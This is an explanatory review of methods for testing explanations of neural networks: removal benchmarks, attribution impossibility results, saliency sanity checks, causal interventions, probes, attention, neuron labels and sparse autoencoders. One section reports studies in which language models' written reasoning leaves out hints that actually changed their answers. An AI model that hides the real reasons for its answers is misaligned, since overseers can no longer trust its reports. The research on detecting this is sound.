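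Retraining fixes one problem, but it means the test is run on a different network from the one the explanation was about. Suppose a loan dataset lists income in both pounds and euros, and the bank's model uses only the figure in pounds. A perfect explanation ranks pounds first. If the analyst deletes that column and retrains, the new model will learn to use euros and accuracy will not drop, so the explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the drop, and recommend deleting at several levels to find the point where the last copy is removed.

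Their demonstration of why retraining is needed has a similar complication. They generated data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and tested a ranking that wrongly put the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started deleting the four informative features. But all sixteen features contained the same source of noise, so a model trained on all of them can use the twelve "uninformative" ones to cancel out noise in the other four, and deleting those twelve does disturb that model. Deletion without retraining therefore measures what this model uses, though strange inputs distort the result, while deletion with retraining measures what a model of this type could learn from the remaining features, which is a property of the data.

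Later work has tried to keep the benefits with less computation. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which needs 99% less computation because it doesn't retrain the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This may partly explain why the methods that removed whole objects did well, since a retrained network can predict a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing object.

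### Can the scores answer the questions people ask?

People usually want feature attribution scores in order to answer a question about the model, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant or whether a hospital's model reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests whether a user who has only the scores can tell which of two behaviours a model has near a particular input.

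Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users often see as advantages.

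A model with a single feature shows what goes wrong. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and compare two models:

- Model A outputs x/2.
- Model B outputs 2x as far as x = 1, and 3 − x after that.

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method has to give the feature a score of 1 in both. But if x rises slightly above 2, A's output goes up and B's goes down. Someone who reads the positive score as advice to increase the feature will be wrong about B. The plain derivative, 0.5 for A and −1 for B, gives the correct direction for both.

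The theorem extends this to models with any number of features, under two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The range of possible models must also be wide enough to include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, while purely linear models do not. Under these conditions, for any rule that turns scores into a verdict,

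specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that it reports the behaviour as absent when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case values over the possible models. A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which meets the limit. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because the model's behaviour far from the input can push the score to any value.

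Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result may not apply to the average trained network. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how each network behaved. They then used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the network was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

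Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on patient survival. In general, a score of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

Their remedy is to state the question precisely and put it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, try n random values of it and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If δ is the size of the range and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

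1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, the range is 0.05 and the user cares about a change of 0.01, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Other proofs establish similar limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about rankings of strongly correlated features. If income and postcode carry nearly the same information, one model may rely more on income and another, equally accurate, more on postcode. A ranking that stays the same for both models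 will be wrong about one of them, unless it puts neither feature above the other.

### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps meet a minimal requirement, that they depend on what the model has learned. They took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output layer down, until they had replaced them all. At each stage they recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals.

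When the network's weights were randomised, the gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight regions of the image. Maps from Guided Backprop and from Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods, hardly changed. With these methods, a network with random weights produced almost the same convincing outline of a bird as a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues compared this with edge detection, which also outlines objects neatly but uses no model.

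With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the heat map after several rounds of randomisation. Each score is multiplied by the change in the pixel itself, so the image can remain visible even when the derivatives are meaningless. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the positive and negative signs, which many heat maps drop, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

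In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise over 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence, although the network had learned nothing about zeros that would help it classify a new image.

A method can fail these tests even if it depends on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found two further problems. A map of pure random noise does very well, because it never resembles the previous map. When only the upper layers are random, an accurate map should stay partly the same, which the tests count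 against it. For example, if the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so that part of the map should stay blank. The paper also found that Guided Backprop clearly beat plain and integrated gradients in a test that covered parts of the image, so the two kinds of test can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. That seems right when every weight is randomised. When only some layers are randomised, Binder and colleagues' argument implies that a similar map is not enough to reject a method.

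Researchers still use the test, but take more care over how they measure similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of the VGG16 network left SplitLRP's maps almost identical on two measures (about 0.99 and 1.00), but their similarity on a third, SSIM, was only 0.45 to 0.56. Binder and colleagues showed that noise could satisfy SSIM, so *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves it out. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a general statistical test, in which a finding about a trained network counts only if it stands out from what the same method finds in randomised copies. They consider this a very low bar. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people.

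Unlike the other tests so far, weight randomisation changes the inside of the model, so it can't be run by someone who only sends inputs and reads outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues classify it as a model intervention. The line between explainability and interpretability is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. The difference lies in the claim being tested. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights wholesale to find out whether an explanation method depended on them, and predicted only that the map would change. Forcing h₁ to zero in the temperature network tests a claim about what h₁ does, and the prediction is an exact output.

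### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write an explanation of its answer, or write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) list models that explain themselves among the possible successors to post-hoc methods, but warn against assuming that their explanations are faithful. Language models are designed to write fluent text, so reading an explanation doesn't test whether it is faithful.

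In the standard test, researchers add a cue that could change the model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the cue. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B. If the model switches to B, the cue very probably caused the switch. An explanation that argues for B on the merits and never mentions the remark has left out the reason the model changed its answer.

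Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included a suggestion from the user and a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake to see whether the answer would change. On some tasks it often didn't, which suggests that the model had not needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

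Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since trained others to reason at length before answering. The newer models' explanations are better but still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often such a model's written reasoning mentioned using a hint that had changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

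In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues avoided the artificiality of a planted hint by asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave fluent arguments for "yes" both times, which suggests that a bias towards one answer preceded the argument. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model looks poor on the hint test and excellent on this one, so neither figure measures its faithfulness in general. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this line of work that written reasoning is typically unfaithful to the model's computation.

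That verdict may be too broad, because when a hint gives away the answer, a model can easily use it without writing anything down. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and found that their reasoning nearly always showed they had used the hint. But the test only checks whether a model leaves out a hint the researcher planted, so passing it doesn't confirm that the rest of the explanation is true.

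## Why can inputs and outputs not show how a model computes?

Even if we knew a model's output for every possible input, we might not know how it computes those outputs, because different calculations can give the same answers. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a neural network that adds three numbers and never makes a mistake. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, or it might add them in some other order. The example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to introduce a method for finding out how a network computes its answers.

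### Two networks that add three numbers

The problem is easiest to see with two such networks side by side. Each takes three numbers, a, b and c:

AB stores a + b and c, then outputs (a + b) + c

BC stores b + c and a, then outputs (b + c) + a

On the input (1, 3, 5), AB stores 4 and 5, BC stores 8 and 1, and both output 9. Their outputs will match on any other input too.

Post-hoc methods cannot distinguish AB from BC. With a baseline of zero, SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the three inputs scores of 1, 3 and 5 in both networks. A linear surrogate also fits both perfectly. AB and BC give the same output for every input, unlike the AND and OR loan models, which had identical SHAP scores but different outputs on some inputs.

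We can distinguish the two networks by changing a value inside them. First, we run each network on (4, 5, 6) and record its first stored value, which is 9 in AB and 11 in BC. Then we run each on (1, 3, 5), but replace its first stored value with the recorded one and let the rest of the calculation proceed. AB adds 9 and 5 and outputs 14, while BC adds 11 and 1 and outputs 12.

The same swap would also reveal two other ways of adding the numbers:

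| First stored value | Copied from (4, 5, 6) | Left over from (1, 3, 5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| b + c | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| a + c | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | nothing | 15 |

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention when they make it in both the network and a proposed account of its steps. They accept that attribution methods measure something causal, and some of these methods can score a network's internal values as well as its inputs. But a single score for each value does not show what that value was computed from. On the input (2, 3, 2), both networks store 5 and 2, so even the scores of the stored values would be the same.

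A network can also give the right answer every time without working in the way its answers suggest. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true/false inputs that is correct on all four combinations. But six of the 32 ways to swap its two internal values between runs produce an output that the proposed explanation of its steps does not predict.

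### Does the difference matter if the outputs are the same?

For someone who only wants the sum, AB and BC are interchangeable. But the example assumes that they agree on every input, and nobody can check that for a large model. People compare real models on a limited number of inputs and then use them on others.

Suppose neither network can store a value above 18. If a tester tries every combination of three digits from 0 to 9, both networks get all 1,000 sums right, because two digits never add up to more than 18. On (10, 10, 1), however, AB stores 18 instead of 20 and outputs 19, while BC correctly outputs 21. On (1, 10, 10), BC fails instead. The tester could have predicted both errors from the limit and what each network stored, but not from the 1,000 correct answers.

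Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Highlighting the label as the part that mattered would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the inside of the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Anyone could have found the mistake without looking inside the network by photographing labelled fruit, but there are too many possible photographs to try them all. Knowing about the neurons helps a tester decide which photographs to try.

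The difference also matters to anyone who wants to change a model. If a developer doubles the first stored value, AB's output for (1, 3, 5) becomes 13 and BC's becomes 17. Suppose the developer wants a + b − c instead of the sum, and retrains only the final step, which multiplies each stored value by a weight and adds the results. AB can learn this by giving c a weight of −1, but BC can't because it has already added b and c together, so any weight that subtracts c also subtracts b.

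### What different kinds of evidence support

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on language models. Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Here h stands for some of the model's activations, y for whether it refuses, and "do" means that the researcher set h to a value instead of observing it.

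| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: p(y given h) | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Someone can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: p(y given do(h = h′)) | Does setting the activations to h′ change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
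| Counterfactual: y if h had been h′, for prompt x₀ | Would the model have refused this harmful request, which it in fact obeyed? | On this run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings. A typical example is "encodes", which can mean that information is present or that the model uses it.

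Joshi and colleagues take a stricter view of the third rung than simple cases require. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To know whether it would have answered "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the values it computes for the Colosseum, a researcher has to keep everything else about that run the same. They argue that copying activations between runs does not by itself guarantee this, and that such counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable. But Karimi notes that the input and any outside randomness stay fixed during a run of a deterministic network. A researcher who has recorded both can repeat the run with one activation changed. The swap therefore shows that AB would have output 14 on (1, 3, 5) if its first stored value had been 9.

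It is much harder to say whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, because researchers would first have to establish which activations amount to recognising harm.

Even on the right rung, an experiment's results may fit several explanations, which is a problem of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues compare it to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet will reveal which one it is, but looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will not. Similarly, changing the inputs of AB and BC can't tell them apart, so the swap is needed.

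However, the swap cannot distinguish the networks if a and c are equal in every input that the researcher has, because a + b then always equals b + c. For example, copying the first stored value from (4, 5, 4) into the run on (1, 3, 1) gives 10 in both networks. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether a language model treats sentiment separately from topic requires texts in which one varies and the other does not.

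### Is changing an input not an intervention too?

When LIME deletes a word or occlusion covers part of a picture, the analyst sets part of the input to a chosen value and observes the effect, which is what the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation requires. These methods therefore seem to provide causal evidence without opening the model.

The objection is correct that changing an input is an intervention. The Stanford AI Lab post treats giving a model an input this way, and describes LIME as a causal analysis with two variables, the input and the output. Joshi and colleagues are less consistent. They list changes to a prompt under intervention, but elsewhere they call the evidence from LIME and SHAP associational, on the grounds that nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. That is a good reason not to use SHAP scores to show how a higher income affects people, but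 changing the income figure still shows how the model responds to it.

Changing an input tests a causal claim about the input and the output, but a claim about the steps between them involves at least one more variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains this using mediation analysis, which splits the total effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

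In the adding example, changing the input from (1, 3, 5) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 9 to 15 in both networks, so the total effect is 6. To find the indirect effect, the analyst keeps the input at (1, 3, 5) and swaps only the first stored value, which raises the output by 5 in AB and by 3 in BC. To find the direct effect, the analyst changes the input to (4, 5, 6) but keeps the first stored value the same. AB then adds 4 and 6 to get 10, a rise of 1, and BC adds 8 and 4 to get 12, a rise of 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to 6 in both networks because the final step is a plain sum, but in other networks they may not add up to the total. Changing the input alone shows the total effect but not how much of it is direct or indirect.

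Changing the inputs can reproduce the result of an internal swap, but it doesn't show which network is being tested. Entering (4, 5, 5) makes a + b equal 9 while c stays at 5, and AB outputs 14, just as it did after the swap, but BC also outputs 14. Likewise, entering (1, 5, 6) makes b + c equal 11 while a stays at 1, and both networks output 12. Each input imitates a swap in one of the networks, so to choose the right input the analyst must already know which network it is, and that is what the experiment was supposed to test.

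The argument also limits what interventions inside a model can show. The values at any layer are the input to all the layers after it, so changing them is an input-output test of the rest of the network. Two networks could both store a + b but calculate it differently, for instance if one first subtracts 1 from a and adds 1 to b. Swapping the stored sum would not reveal this difference. Looking inside the model divides one large unknown step into several smaller ones, and how finely to divide it depends on what the explanation is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts this and holds that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision.

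### What philosophers require of an explanation

The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential account of causal explanation based on interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, "the bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher" is a genuine causal explanation, so Woodward's view gives no reason to dismiss post-hoc methods. But it also implies that a claim about a stored value is a claim about what would happen if that value changed, and AB and BC show that changing the inputs may not be enough to find out.

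Kästner and Crook take a more demanding idea of explanation from biology. A biologist explains an organism by breaking its behaviour down into functions, finding the parts that perform them and manipulating those parts to see how they work together. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study trained networks the same way, though they concede that this takes more time and labour than methods such as LIME.

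Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to detect curves. To test whether the neurons were instead responding to particular curved objects, the team showed the model artificial curves. The neurons responded regardless of the curves' colour or fill. The team also traced the connections back to the input through about 50,000 weights. They then built a replacement for the curve detectors, setting its weights by hand according to their account of how the originals worked, and its responses closely resembled those of the originals.

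Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the account would very probably have failed if it were false. The replacement is impressive, since a vague or mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector. But the test still compares only outputs, this time from one part of the network. AB would pass the same test as a replacement for BC. The case for the account rests just as much on the connections the researchers traced.

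*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) treats an explanation as scientific only if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. A test is most useful when one hypothesis predicts a result that its rival rules out. For example, Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, which a vital force in the pollen might have caused. He then saw particles of lifeless material move the same way, which counted against the vital force.

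The mathematics of evidence shows why ordinary runs are no help with AB and BC. By Bayes' rule, a new observation E changes the odds between two hypotheses as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(E if AB is right) / P(E if BC is right)

On any ordinary run, both hypotheses predict the same sum with certainty, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same however many inputs the analyst tries. After the swap, an output of 14 has probability 1 under AB and 0 under BC, so the result rules out one of them.

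This argument supports testing explanations, but a test does not always require looking inside the model. Boge and Mosig mainly want to know what scientists can learn about the world from a model, and for that it may be enough to know what information the model uses. They describe an experiment in which particle physicists removed certain physical information from a network's data, and the network's performance collapsed. Adding the same information explicitly had hardly helped, so the network had evidently learned to extract it on its own. The experiment tested that claim well but did not show how the network extracted the information.

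*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. "Add a and b, then add c" is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to AB. No input-output test could falsify it for BC, so meeting the paper's requirement that explanations be falsifiable takes a test inside the network. The paper acknowledges that the search for explanatorily faithful explanations depends on an unproved conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

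In practice, the steps may not be as tidy as AB or BC. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The model learned to do this perfectly. At each layer, they looked for a part of the activations that, when swapped, behaved like one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them or the sum of all three.

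Up to the fourth layer, the model held the three numbers separately, and by the eleventh it had added them all. In the layers between, a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. But none of the three partial sums fitted completely, so Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a single layer holds different quantities for different inputs. The model gets all 1,000 possible sums right, so its answers could not have shown this.

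## Why is reading a model's internals not enough?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation as it runs, but the recordings don't show which activations affect the output. Suppose the adding network AB, which outputs (a + b) + c, also stores b + c and multiplies it by zero in the final step. A researcher who records that value on thousands of inputs will find that it always equals b + c, and may conclude that the network adds b and c first, even though changing the value would have no effect on the output.

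Researchers read the activations of real networks in several ways, and this problem comes up with all of them.

### Probes and amnesic probing

To build a probe, a researcher records a language model's activations for many words, labels each word with a property such as its part of speech, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does much better than always guessing the most common label, the property is decodable. Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers found many decodable properties this way. However, a model doesn't necessarily use every property that a probe can decode.

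Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested that conclusion by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model got worse. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe, which multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, to predict the property.
2. Find a projection P for which WPh = 0, and replace h with Ph. The probe can now get nothing from the activations.
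3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any information may make BERT's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random for comparison. The table gives their results for four properties at BERT's last layer. BERT's accuracy started at about 94% because the word it was predicting was included in its input.

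| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

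BERT's last step evidently relied on information about parts of speech. In one version of the experiment, removing this information changed the predictions "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Information about phrase boundaries was nearly as easy to decode, but removing it did no harm to the predictions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, how accurately a probe decoded a property did not correlate with how much removing it damaged the predictions, although six is a small number for a correlation.

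A removal can also take out more than the researcher intended. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical relations such as subject and object. Erasing those relations had meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage, so this result is weak evidence about grammar.

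The finding about phrase boundaries is also limited in scope. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and removed phrase boundaries from its middle layers, its predictions got somewhat worse, so BERT may use those boundaries earlier on. The method removes only what a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from an early layer, probes could often recover most of that information from later layers.

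### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

A probe needs training, but attention weights look readable as they are. An attention layer gives each word in a text a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the average

h = Σ αₜhₜ

where hₜ is the activation vector at word t. The model then bases its prediction on h. Many papers displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

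Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) argued that treating attention weights as explanations was usually a mistake. If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output. Jain and Wallace mostly tested recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry information from word to word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, another measure of importance, was only 0.37. They also shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, and the prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight.

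They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. For one negative review, the network originally attended to "waste", but with the new weights it attended to "was" and gave the same output. The main exception was a set of hospital notes for patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words determine those predictions.

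Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the low correlation between attention weights and gradients. The vector at "waste" that reaches the attention layer also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on that vector is not necessarily a high weight on that word. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

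Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network's attention weights are not arbitrary, because the parts that compute them are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had inserted a separate set of weights for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Such weights unsurprisingly exist, since an average review has 179 words and the weights have to match only one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that attention may offer one explanation even if others exist.

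To support this with experiments, they first forced all the attention weights to be equal. Performance on two news datasets hardly changed, so attention was not needed there and those datasets could not be used to settle the question. They then trained a complete second network to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. It did so, but the attention patterns differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they used each network's attention weights to guide a simple model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a network trained to differ and 0.40 with equal weights (1 is perfect). The original weights also gave clearly higher scores on two of the other three datasets.

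The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that misleading attention patterns exist and advise against treating attention as the only faithful account of a prediction. Their second network, like BC, the other adding network, shows that the predictions do not determine the steps, but it does not make a description of the first network wrong. Their guided model shows that attention weights contain useful information about words, which is the kind of evidence a probe gives. Jain and Wallace tested more directly whether the original network's output depended on where its attention went, by making changes to that network, and found that for many texts it hardly did.

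Both papers tested small networks that are now dated, so their figures may not apply to current language models, which have many attention layers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to score input words when saliency methods exist for that purpose.

### Written labels for neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short labels, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. To test each label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

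*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested, on new sentences, 300 neuron labels that had previously scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of what the neurons responded to. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence.

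Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The score will therefore almost never reflect the mistake, even though the label is wrong about one of its two years.

Even a perfect label of this kind describes only when a neuron is active, so Huang and colleagues also tested the neurons' effect on the output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, copying in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, swapping the activations of neurons picked out by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as swapping those of randomly chosen neurons; the exception was a task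 involving numbers.

Neurons whose activations most closely matched the concept in the test sentences did much better. So the layers contained neurons that mattered for the task, but the labels had mostly failed to identify them. However, it took hundreds of these neurons at a time, and Huang and colleagues found no task where a single neuron was enough. They concluded that individual neurons are probably the wrong thing to label.

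### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to find these directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

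x ≈ x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction, usually called a feature, and zⱼ is the amount of it in x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Neither term rewards features that mean something to people, so a language model writes labels for them afterwards, as it did for neurons.

The scoring is also much the same. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests a language model designed to have readable neurons, GPT-4o mini describes the texts that activate a neuron most. It then uses the description to predict which of 20 new texts activate the neuron (half of them do). Its average accuracy was 87% for the new design and 57% for an ordinary network, compared with 50% for guessing.

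In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise instead of words, the scores fell almost to chance.

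The labels on the random networks can be accurate. A random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and a label that names the word will be correct even though it describes something the network never learned. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in the random copies they did not. They claim that a high average score cannot show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, but they do not claim that the autoencoders learn nothing.

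In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged, kept part of the autoencoder at or close to random values, and trained the rest. The labels from this partly random autoencoder scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

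The partly random autoencoders also matched the trained ones (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of causal editing, which changes features and checks whether the language model's output changes as intended. Being able to steer a model with a set of features is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses those features.

### Turning activations into text

Some newer methods use a language model to describe an activation without a dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the oracle identified a secret word ("tree") from the activations of a model that had learned to give hints about the word without ever saying it.

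As *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle can also reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and relying on that. The user then learns nothing they couldn't have learned from the text. Secret-word models help rule this out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same prompt to several models with different secret words, so reconstructing the prompt cannot reveal which word belongs to which model.

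In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reconstructs the source text from an activation and writes it out. A separate model then answers questions from that text. Users can see what an answer was based on, which makes invented details easier to spot.

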